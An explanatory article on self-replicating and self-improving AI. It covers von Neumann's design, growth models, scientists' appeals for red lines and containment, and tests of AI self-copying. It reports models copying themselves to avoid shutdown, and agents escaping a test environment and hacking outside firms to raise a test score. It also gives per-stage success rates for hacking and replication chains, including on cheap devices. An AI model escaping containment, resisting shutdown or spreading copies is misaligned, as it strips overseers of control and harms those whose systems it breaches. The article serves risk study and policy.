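# Self-replicating and self-improving machines: the precautions scientists recommend to laboratories, and how they could be enforced

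## What a self-replicating machine is and how its numbers grow

A self-replicating machine is a machine or program that makes a working copy of itself. Living things do this routinely, but most machines do not. A lathe can cut the parts for another lathe, but a person has to guide the cutting and assemble the parts. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself without help. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the early history of such machines, recounts how Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first computer experiments with self-copying numbers in 1953.

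For a long time, self-replicating machines were studied mainly by theorists and by engineers planning factories on the Moon. They now concern laboratories (any company, university or institute that builds or tests such machines) because AI systems can operate computers, and a program that does this well enough can install itself on another computer. Some of these systems can also help improve themselves. The precautions that scientists recommend are meant to ensure that people can stop both processes.

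A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, its *weights*. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. An *agent* is a model with tools attached, such as a command line or a payment account, so it can carry out a task in many steps. A *copy* is a running instance produced by replication.

*Self-replication* means that a machine or program produces a working copy of itself, even if a person ordered and supervised the copying. *Autonomous replication* means that an AI system copies itself to new computers, and keeps the copies running, without human help. Published definitions differ on what a system must do to qualify. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires an agent to put its weights, its code and the software they run on onto other machines without supervision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also requires it to earn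 money, acquire computing resources and adapt to security measures. A system could therefore meet the first definition in a short experiment but have no way to pay for the servers it needs to keep running.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes a system's *capability*, which is whether it succeeds if it tries to replicate, from its *propensity*, which is whether it seeks to replicate at all. A system with the capability but no propensity is still dangerous if someone tells it to spread.

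*Self-improvement* means that an AI system raises its own abilities or builds a more able successor. *Containment* means barriers that limit what a machine can reach, however it behaves. A strict form is the *air gap*, which dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* describes as isolating a computer or network from outside networks, including the internet and Wi-Fi.

### Von Neumann's scheme

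A machine can build another as complicated as itself, as organisms do when they reproduce, even though the builder seems to need both a complete plan of the new machine and the means to follow it. In his lectures of December 1949, preserved in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann described such a machine, which floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts. It has a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives, a copier, B, which duplicates any description, and a control unit, C, which switches A and B on in turn. The machine reproduces when it is given a description of A, B and C together. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the cycle, which starts when C has B make two copies of the description. A then follows one copy to build a new A, B and C from loose parts. Finally, C attaches the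 other copy to the new machine and releases the new machine, which can then do the same.

The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy without reading it. Because the machine copies the description directly, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Both uses are necessary. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out that a constructor given its own description builds a second constructor but does not copy the description, so the second constructor has nothing to work from. Living cells use the same arrangement. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (Lano, 2023) identifies the copier with the replisome, the molecular machinery that copies a bacterium's DNA, and the description with the genetic code.

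Von Neumann's constructor could build any machine, but a replicator only has to be able to make itself, as a commentator remarks in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's survey of the field.

A computer can both run an AI system's weights and copy them as plain data, but the weights file does nothing by itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that copying any computer file requires an operating system, which is not part of the file. An AI system becomes a self-replicator only when it can itself operate the outside machinery needed to copy it.

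### Three kinds of replicator

Every replicator depends on something it cannot make, and that dependence gives a laboratory its hold.

Software needs the least to copy itself, only a computer to run on and, if it is an AI system, its weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes how an agent can copy itself to someone else's computer. It must break in, transfer its weights, prompts and harness (the program that connects the model to its tools), and get the model running there. AI systems have already done this in tests. A program can also rent computers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents EternalSeedBox, which pays for servers in Bitcoin and sets up new instances of itself on them. Neither method requires manufacturing anything, so the speed of copying depends on how fast data moves and how many suitable computers are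 within reach.

Physical machines have replicated themselves only partially because they need parts and energy. Von Neumann planned to leave fuel and energy out of his first design. *Self-replicating Machines*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, gives the example of RepRap, a 3D printer dating from 2005 that makes a substantial fraction of its own parts, while people supply the rest. Designers can also deliberately make a machine depend on things it can't provide for itself. The overview lists a specific feedstock, an outside energy source and a step in each cycle that only a human can perform.

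Engineered organisms, such as bacteria with altered DNA, need nutrients and tolerable surroundings. They already have working machinery for copying themselves. A laboratory can choose what to feed them, but it cannot send instructions to a microbe that has escaped. Their descendants also vary in ways nobody designed.

A precaution that works well against one kind of self-replicating machine can be useless against another. Withholding spare parts stops a printer from copying itself but has no effect on a program, for which the nearest equivalent is withholding computers, money and passwords.

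### How the numbers grow

Suppose that each copy makes another in a fixed time T, the doubling time. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the number of machines doubles every day, one machine becomes 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, after 30 days. If it doubles every three days, there are 2^10, or 1,024, after the same period, about a millionth as many.

Delay in noticing the problem has a similar effect. If the number of copies doubles every day, a team that discovers them on day 10 faces 1,024, and on day 20 just over a million. The number grows exponentially with both the replication rate and the time before anyone intervenes, which is faster than the proportional increase in danger that IEEE describes.

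The formula also describes only the early phase. Each copy needs somewhere to run, so growth slows as the available places fill up. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines a related case, an attack that spreads between AI agents through what they share. It found that total infections rose roughly in a straight line, not exponentially, because the supply of uninfected agents ran down.

The formula leaves out the removal of copies, which happens when operators delete them, servers fail or server rent goes unpaid. To include removal, we can use the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of new copies one copy makes before it is removed. Starting from N₀ copies, the expected number after g generations is N₀ × R^g, which grows only while R is above 1. Over thirty generations, a thousand copies would fall to about 42 if R were 0.9 and grow to about 17,400 if R were 1.1.

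That is an average, and chance matters a good deal when there are few copies. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) simulates agents that each make eight attempts to launch further agents, with a fixed probability of approval for each attempt. When agents averaged 0.9 successful launches, no population reached 100,000. When they averaged 1.1, 21% of populations did. That average corresponds to an approval rate of 13.75%, so a gatekeeper could reject about 86% of requests and still fail to contain the population.

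R is easier to use if one takes it apart. Let a be the number of copies that a running copy launches per day, p the share of those that reach a computer where they can run, and L the average number of days before removal. Then

R = a × p × L

With four launches a day, one in ten successful, and five days before removal, R is 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2. Halving any one factor reduces R to 1. Cutting all three by 30% reduces it to about 0.69, so several mediocre precautions can work as well as one good one, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Each main precaution acts mostly on one factor.

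| Factor | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Copies made (a) | caps on the number of copies or generations; human approval for each new copy |
| Routes out (p) | air gaps and other containment; guarding the weights; control of money and passwords |
| Time before removal (L) | monitoring; prompt incident reports; rehearsed shutdown |

The last row comes with a deadline. If copies would double every day when left alone, removal has to reach the average copy within about 1.4 days to hold the number level. Three-day doubling allows about 4.3 days. (The limit is T divided by the natural logarithm of 2. It assumes that copies multiply at a steady rate and that removal strikes all of them alike, which a copy that hides well would upset.)

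Copies may reproduce at very different rates, which an average doesn't show. Across the twelve runs in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of the 318 infected agents infected no others, while the most prolific 20% accounted for 69% of transmissions. If self-copying systems behave the same way, finding the few copies that spread the most would be more useful than deleting many that don't spread.

Holding R below 1 does not eliminate unauthorised copies if authorised machines keep producing them. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, considers authorised copies that occasionally produce unauthorised ones. Every unauthorised line may die out, yet their total can rise without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding and producing more of them. If the number of escapes per generation is steady, the total levels off. With ten escapes per generation and an R of 0.9, it levels off at a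 hundred copies. Epidemiologists know the same problem. *Epidemic Transmission Modelling on the Birth-death Evolving Network with Indirect Contacts* (2026) reports that simulated infections died out at or below the threshold, but it assumes that no infected newcomers arrive.

### Copying and improving

Copying increases the number of systems without changing what each one can do. Self-improvement makes a system more capable and can happen without any copying. If an improved system stays on one machine, an operator who keeps control of that machine can switch it off.

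Zhang and colleagues adopt a three-level scale for self-improvement. At the bottom is a program that alters its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. In the middle is a system that gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. At the top is a system that improves its own capacity to improve, which is *recursive self-improvement* in the strong sense. They judged in 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the top level, and that most attempts at unaided self-improvement level off quickly, often because there is no reliable outside check on whether a change helped. However, they count only improvement without human intervention, so a model that writes much of its successor's code under engineers' direction would not qualify, even though it would speed up the work.

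Von Neumann considered both processes from the start. He thought machines below some critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines more capable than themselves, a process that might become "explosive". His scheme allows for this if a further unit, D, which does some other job, is added to A, B and C and included in the description. A change to the part of the description that covers D passes to every later machine, while a change that damages A, B or C usually produces a machine that cannot reproduce.

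The growth formula partly explains why scientists fear self-replication and self-improvement together more than either alone. Suppose the number of copies starts at one and doubles every three days, until after 15 days the copies improve enough to double daily. There would be 32 copies after the first 15 days, and the next 15 days would multiply them by 32,768, for a total of 1,048,576. Without the improvement, there would be 1,024. A more able system might also find more routes out and last longer before removal, so improvement can raise all three factors of R at once.

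The other part of the reason is selection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that if copies differ and pass on their differences, those that are better at evading detection or covering their costs will make up a growing share of the population. This can happen without anyone intending it. Unlike organisms, which have to wait for lucky mutations, AI systems could improve by design and pass on what they had acquired. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research stressed this difference when it announced work by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry on what they call evolvable AI. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from the open environment.

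Researchers disagree about how near the second scenario is. In a commentary, Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because testers see only how a system behaves and may miss a rare catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, but grant that this copying is not yet a result of evolution.

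Boudry has a point about timing. Those experiments concern copying, and Cadotte observes that evidence of evolution would also have to show that inherited differences affect which lines leave descendants. For now, people also control which lines grow by deciding which systems get computing power, and this will probably remain true at least initially, according to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). But autonomous replication would end that control, and the argument for acting early doesn't depend on evolution having begun. A more practical difficulty, which Rana and Singh (2026) raise in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, is that regulators have no reproducible way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls on its copying.

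## What scientists have asked laboratories to do

Since 2017, groups of scientists have published several short statements on how laboratories should handle AI systems that copy or improve themselves. The main ones are the Asilomar AI Principles (2017), a statement from a meeting in Beijing (2024), the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) and two letters from 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* and one on containment. A September 2026 research paper on automated AI research belongs with them. Some of these address laboratories directly, while others address governments, often because the signatories doubt that a laboratory will hold back while its competitors carry on.

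### From Asilomar to Beijing

The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held at Asilomar in California, and were not prompted by an accident. Biologists had met at the same place in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering, and policy writers often cite that meeting as a success for self-regulation by scientists.

Under principle 22 of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The principle doesn't specify the measures. If a company trained a model to write software and the model turned out to be able to copy itself, the company could also argue that the principle doesn't apply, because nobody designed the model to self-replicate.

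Under principle 5, teams should also cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and under principle 7, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm. Neither principle gives anyone outside the laboratory a right to check. A California legislature resolution, available on LegiScan, reproduces the full list of principles.

The Beijing statement went further. About two dozen people signed it in March 2024 at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. They included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao), and the heads of two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and RealAI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials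 and company heads on the second day, and the officials were enthusiastic. Again, no particular incident prompted the meeting. The signatories were looking ahead, and compared the task to the coordination that helped avert nuclear war.

Scientists have proposed *red lines*, which are things that no AI system should be allowed to do or be able to do. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to an AI system that builds its own successor.

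The wording limits what a system is *able* to do, so a system crosses the line by having the ability, even if it never uses it. Since some agents have already copied themselves in tests, laboratories have arguably crossed it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) restates the line as a limit on what a system is *allowed* to do. Laboratories can comply with that version more easily, because they can forbid an act without removing the ability, but it works only if the system obeys or if barriers stop it when it doesn't.

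The signatories require both human approval and human assistance but don't say how much assistance is enough. A laboratory could comply while having AI systems write nearly all of a successor's code, provided that people approve the work and take some part in it. The rule would have little effect if those people approved the work without checking it.

The Beijing signatories also described how to enforce their red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers, not regulators, would bear the burden of proof and have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a red line. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets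 on safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice in September 2024, added incident reporting and specified that developers should show national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines.

### Appeals to governments

The Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, at a United Nations meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), lists more than 200 people and 70 organisations, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao, former presidents, economists and the actor Stephen Fry. The organisers cited recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI, and developers' own indications that their newest models were approaching dangerous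 levels of capability.

Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but they don't name the lines. Self-replication comes up only in the website's frequently asked questions, which include, as one example, a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The organisers say the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing any specific red line and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions. Leaving the lines open probably made it easier for people with very different concerns to sign, but it also means that a signature isn't evidence of support for a limit on self-replication.

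Some laboratory staff signed the Global Call, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Jackson (2025) pointed out in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, did not. Both had backed an earlier statement that called AI risk a global priority. Jackson thought the crucial difference between the two documents was that the Global Call asked for binding rules.

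Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't ask for any binding rule. All its signatories work for companies that build the most capable AI models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 1,134 of them on the first day, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The signatories are concerned about self-improvement and don't mention self-replication. They write that if AI systems take over AI research, capabilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them.

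The scientists turned to a government because, they write, competition puts each company and each country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this in its title as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. Promises to hold back don't solve this unless every laboratory makes them and someone can check that they are kept.

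Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the letter's signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they want the option of slowing down later, not a pause. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to fully automating AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) overstates this, taking the letter to claim that the companies are close.

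The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face. Axios reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a test of hacking skill. The letter is about automated research and doesn't mention escapes, though the press treated it as a response to the breach and some signatories did have the breach in mind. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own research on recursive self-improvement from the month before.

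On 28 September 2026, two of the signatories, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on automated AI research with Hinton, Bengio and others. Pachocki had also signed the Global Call, as had Hinton and Bengio. Co-writing a paper is a larger commitment than signing a letter, because co-authors are responsible for a whole argument rather than a few sentences.

### The letter on containment

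After the July breach, Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported incidents in which their systems had hacked autonomously, according to dpa-AFX. On 13 October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries responded with an open letter. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who also signed, said that models were breaking containment during testing and that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

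The signatories' first recommendation is that organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of hacking should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems" and initially keep such models behind an air gap by default. They also want an international body to standardise methods for safely connecting models to the internet and to keep a record of containment failures. Laboratories would have to report each failure to that body, which would eventually make it public.

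The broadcaster CNA adds that the signatories want independent oversight and consider voluntary commitments insufficient. That criticism applies to the White House accord that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in September, which has no formal means of enforcement. Not every official thinks new institutions are necessary. A few days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the European Commission, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

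The three recommendations matter to both self-replication and self-improvement, although none mentions either. An agent that can break into another company's computers can already take the first step toward installing a copy of itself there, and an air gap blocks that route whatever the agent's goal.

### What the appeals share and what they leave out

The table compares the five signed statements.

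| Appeal | Limit copying or self-improvement | Contain | Report | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | "Strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to do either | Not specified | No; causes of harm should be traceable | No |
| Beijing statement (2024) | Neither without human approval and assistance | No | Registration of large models and training runs; incident reporting added in Venice | National rules, with market access tied to an international audit |
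| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Only as an example on its website | Only through examples, such as no uncontrolled release of hacking agents | No | International agreement by the end of 2026 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | Tools for slowing automated AI research; nothing on copying | No | No | Develops the means but sets no rule |
| Letter on containment (2026) | No | Air gap by default for models that can hack | To an international body, and eventually to the public | Independent oversight and compulsory reports |

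Self-improvement is the most common concern, though the demands range from a prohibition in the Beijing text to preparations for a possible slowdown in *Pacing the Frontier*. Three of the five texts address enforcement from outside the laboratory. Copying is a less common concern. The Asilomar and Beijing texts address it directly and the Global Call gives it as an example, but neither 2026 letter makes a request about it. General demands for containment are even less common, and only the October signatories specify what they want laboratories to do about it.

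None of the five asks for a numerical limit on copies. The only figures given are the one-third share of budgets that the Beijing signatories want spent on safety and the Global Call's deadline. The Beijing signatories also mention thresholds of computing power that would trigger registration, but they give no values for them.

In effect, the Beijing line permits no unapproved copies and any number of approved ones. This is a weakness if approved copies occasionally produce unapproved ones. Suppose that in each generation one approved copy in 10,000 produces an unapproved one, and that the reproduction number among unapproved copies is 0.9. In a laboratory with 100,000 approved copies, these would produce ten unapproved ones per generation, and the unapproved population would level off at a hundred. With a million approved copies, it would level off at a thousand.

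The signatories don't explain why they left out a cap. A number would be hard to agree on. Companies serve their customers by running many instances of one model at once, so a limit low enough to matter for safety might interfere with ordinary business. The appeals give laboratories little guidance on that trade-off.

The Beijing line and the October letter complement one another. The Beijing line affects one of the three factors that determine the reproduction number, which is how many copies a system makes. The October letter affects the routes out and, if reports reach other laboratories quickly, how long a copy survives. A laboratory that followed only the most recent letter would have better containment but no rule about copying inside the laboratory.

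### Were the incidents engineering failures?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI.

The signatories concede part of this. They describe some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and accept that stronger test environments and procedures could have prevented them. But the two sides draw different conclusions. If careless engineering let the agents out, each company might fix its own engineering, and there would be less need for an international body. The signatories can answer that several leading companies reported such failures within a few months, and that shared standards and incident reports exist to deal with exactly this kind of failure.

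The July breach provides some evidence for both sides. According to Fortune, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. Routine patching can't fix a vulnerability that nobody has found, which suggests that ordinary practice becomes less adequate as models get better at finding them. However, the models could reach the internet only because a connection existed, and leaving out that connection is a long-established engineering choice. LeCun's diagnosis would look much weaker if models kept escaping from laboratories that had followed good security practice.

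His objection leaves the case for containment mostly intact, because a badly built test environment needs fixing whatever one thinks of AI's future. It does count against treating the break-ins as evidence that AI systems will soon improve themselves beyond human control. LeCun also has separate reasons to doubt that AI will do so. In 2025 he argued that current large language models were overrated and heading for a technological dead end, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. If he is right, the demands about self-improvement are premature.

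Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, thinks these appeals ask for too little. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces his comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, in which he accuses the drafters of "softpedaling" and asks what good security measures are against machines that improve themselves past human intelligence. His doubt would also apply to an air gap. Even if he is right, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not such machines, and better barriers might well have stopped them.

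### What a signature count can show

The signature counts are less exact than they look. The Future of Life Institute's page on the Asilomar AI Principles gives 5,720 signatures at the top, but further down it reports 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, a total of 3,542. The total for *Pacing the Frontier* depends on the day. It was 1,134 at launch and 1,224 a day later, and Simon Willison gives 1,324 on his weblog. The launch-day list, as saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so outsiders can't check almost a quarter of the signatures.

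Many employees signed the letter, but they were a small share of the laboratories' staff. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI, 1.9% for Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, and about 4% for all of them together. The other 96% don't necessarily disagree, since some may never have seen the letter and others may have agreed but preferred not to sign. LinkedIn's totals also include staff who don't work on research. Thezvi adds that the share was much higher among the most senior researchers, which is more informative than the overall percentage. Learning what employees in general think would require a survey of a random sample of them.

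People who sign the same text may also want different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he thought the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy signed it and wrote that she was against stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. All three could sign because the letter asks only for preparations. thezvi thinks limiting the request was the right choice, since a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. But it means the number of signatures measures support only for those preparations.

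Counting each appeal as a separate expert opinion would also be misleading, because many of the same people signed them. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the Beijing statement, the Global Call and the October letter. Zaremba and Pachocki signed the Global Call and *Pacing the Frontier*.

A list of signatories can show who was willing to take a position in public, which is informative when taking it might harm them or when they would normally be on opposite sides. The two dozen Beijing signatures show that senior scientists and some company heads from China would endorse the same prohibition as their Western colleagues, which bears on whether an international rule is possible. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatures show that concern about automated research extends beyond outside critics, but they are weaker evidence of courage because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

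The number of signatures on a statement does not show that laboratories will comply with it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and its letter now has 31,810 signatures, many times more than any of the five statements except the Asilomar principles. The Decoder concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. OpenAI did pause training in the summer of 2026, but Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to do so.

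## How close AI systems are to copying themselves

In tests, AI systems can install a working model on another computer. Some have broken into the computer first, and a few of the copies have made further copies. Nobody has shown an AI system doing all this on the open internet and keeping its copies running there. How much the tests should worry a laboratory depends on what the researchers supplied and what the system had to do itself.

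### Copying to a machine within reach

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a test of two *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone may download. They gave Meta's Llama31-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tools for operating a computer and told them to replicate. Over ten trials, the Meta model produced a separate, working copy of itself 50% of the time and the Alibaba model 90%, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. In one version of the test, the system had to detect an approaching shutdown and copy itself before it happened. In another, its copy had to make a further copy. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models often solved the problem themselves, for example by stopping other programs or restarting the machine.

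The researchers described this as crossing a red line. The achievement was more modest than that sounds, because they had given the models access to the machine and told them what to do. The models still had to copy files, start a program and fix errors, as a system administrator would.

In 2025 the same group reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target. That model is less than half the size of the two in the first study, so by 2025 a model no longer had to be especially large to copy itself to a machine it could access directly.

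### Testing the skills separately

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the laboratory, running them on new computers, and staying on those computers for a long time. AISI tested five leading models in 2025 and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

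Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The scoring was generous, since a model had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. A model with the same one-in-14 chance of success on each attempt would score slightly above 50%.

AISI has since reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

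An AI system can score well on separate tasks and still have a low chance of completing the whole job. If a system had a 60% chance of success at each of four stages, and any failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. This also makes late progress look sudden. If the chance at each stage rose to 90%, the system would finish about 66% of the time.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

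Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the stages together. Its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, reports more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into a computer that the researchers had deliberately left vulnerable and install a model and its harness there. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests. The table gives the results against the standard first target.

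| Model | Runs refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
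| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Each model had only 36 runs, so the true rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, far enough apart that the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

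The percentages leave out refusals. Counting them as failures lowers Opus 4.6's score to 72% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring capability, because refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers worded the task. Anyone with an open-weight model can also retrain it not to refuse. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google" for removing a model's safeguards works.

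Hacking skill accounts for very little of the rise. The newer models mainly improved at the tedious work after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights across in only eight and got the new copy working in two. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs and got six copies working. Opus 4.6 completed both steps most of the time. Because even Opus 4, the oldest of the three, broke in every time, the test can't measure how much better the newer models are at breaking into a well-defended machine.

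None of the commercial models copied itself. Their weights are stored on company servers that the agents couldn't access, so Palisade had the models install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can spread a weaker model. Any further spread would depend on Qwen's success rate, because each copy would be Qwen.

The open-weight models copied themselves. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target. Its copies succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target, and their copies succeeded in 6% against a third. Each target was of a different kind, so the success rate may have fallen because the targets got harder, not because the copies were less able. The researchers found that the copies mostly kept their ability to attack.

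In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented computer in Canada. Without human intervention, it copied itself to computers in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment. At that model's success rate of 33%, three copies in a row should succeed about once in 27 attempts, so the demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not that it is typical.

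The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. If one attempt in three succeeds, each copy must make more than three attempts on average for the population to grow. The researchers put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days and produce about 80 new copies, provided there was always another target as easy as Palisade's. If real attempts succeeded only one-eightieth as often, R would be about 1. Nobody has measured the real success rate, which matters more to the danger than whether the laboratory rate is 33% or 81%.

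### Spreading through cheap devices

A computer *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype AI worm built by researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. It uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' graphics processors to work out how to infect more. In the heading, Clark writes that self-replicating AI viruses "are here".

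Worms of this kind need powerful processors, which are mostly in data centres, where operators can find them and switch them off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether household electronics would be enough. Both work for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. They ran separate experiments on three parts of the problem.

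Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), got a model running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of machine. Whoever writes an ordinary computer worm has to prepare it for each type in advance.

Another was computing power. The researchers ran a single larger model across 15 linked off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the speed as 0.39 tokens per second, or about one token (a word or part of one) every two and a half seconds.

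The researchers also tested the spread on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tried could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

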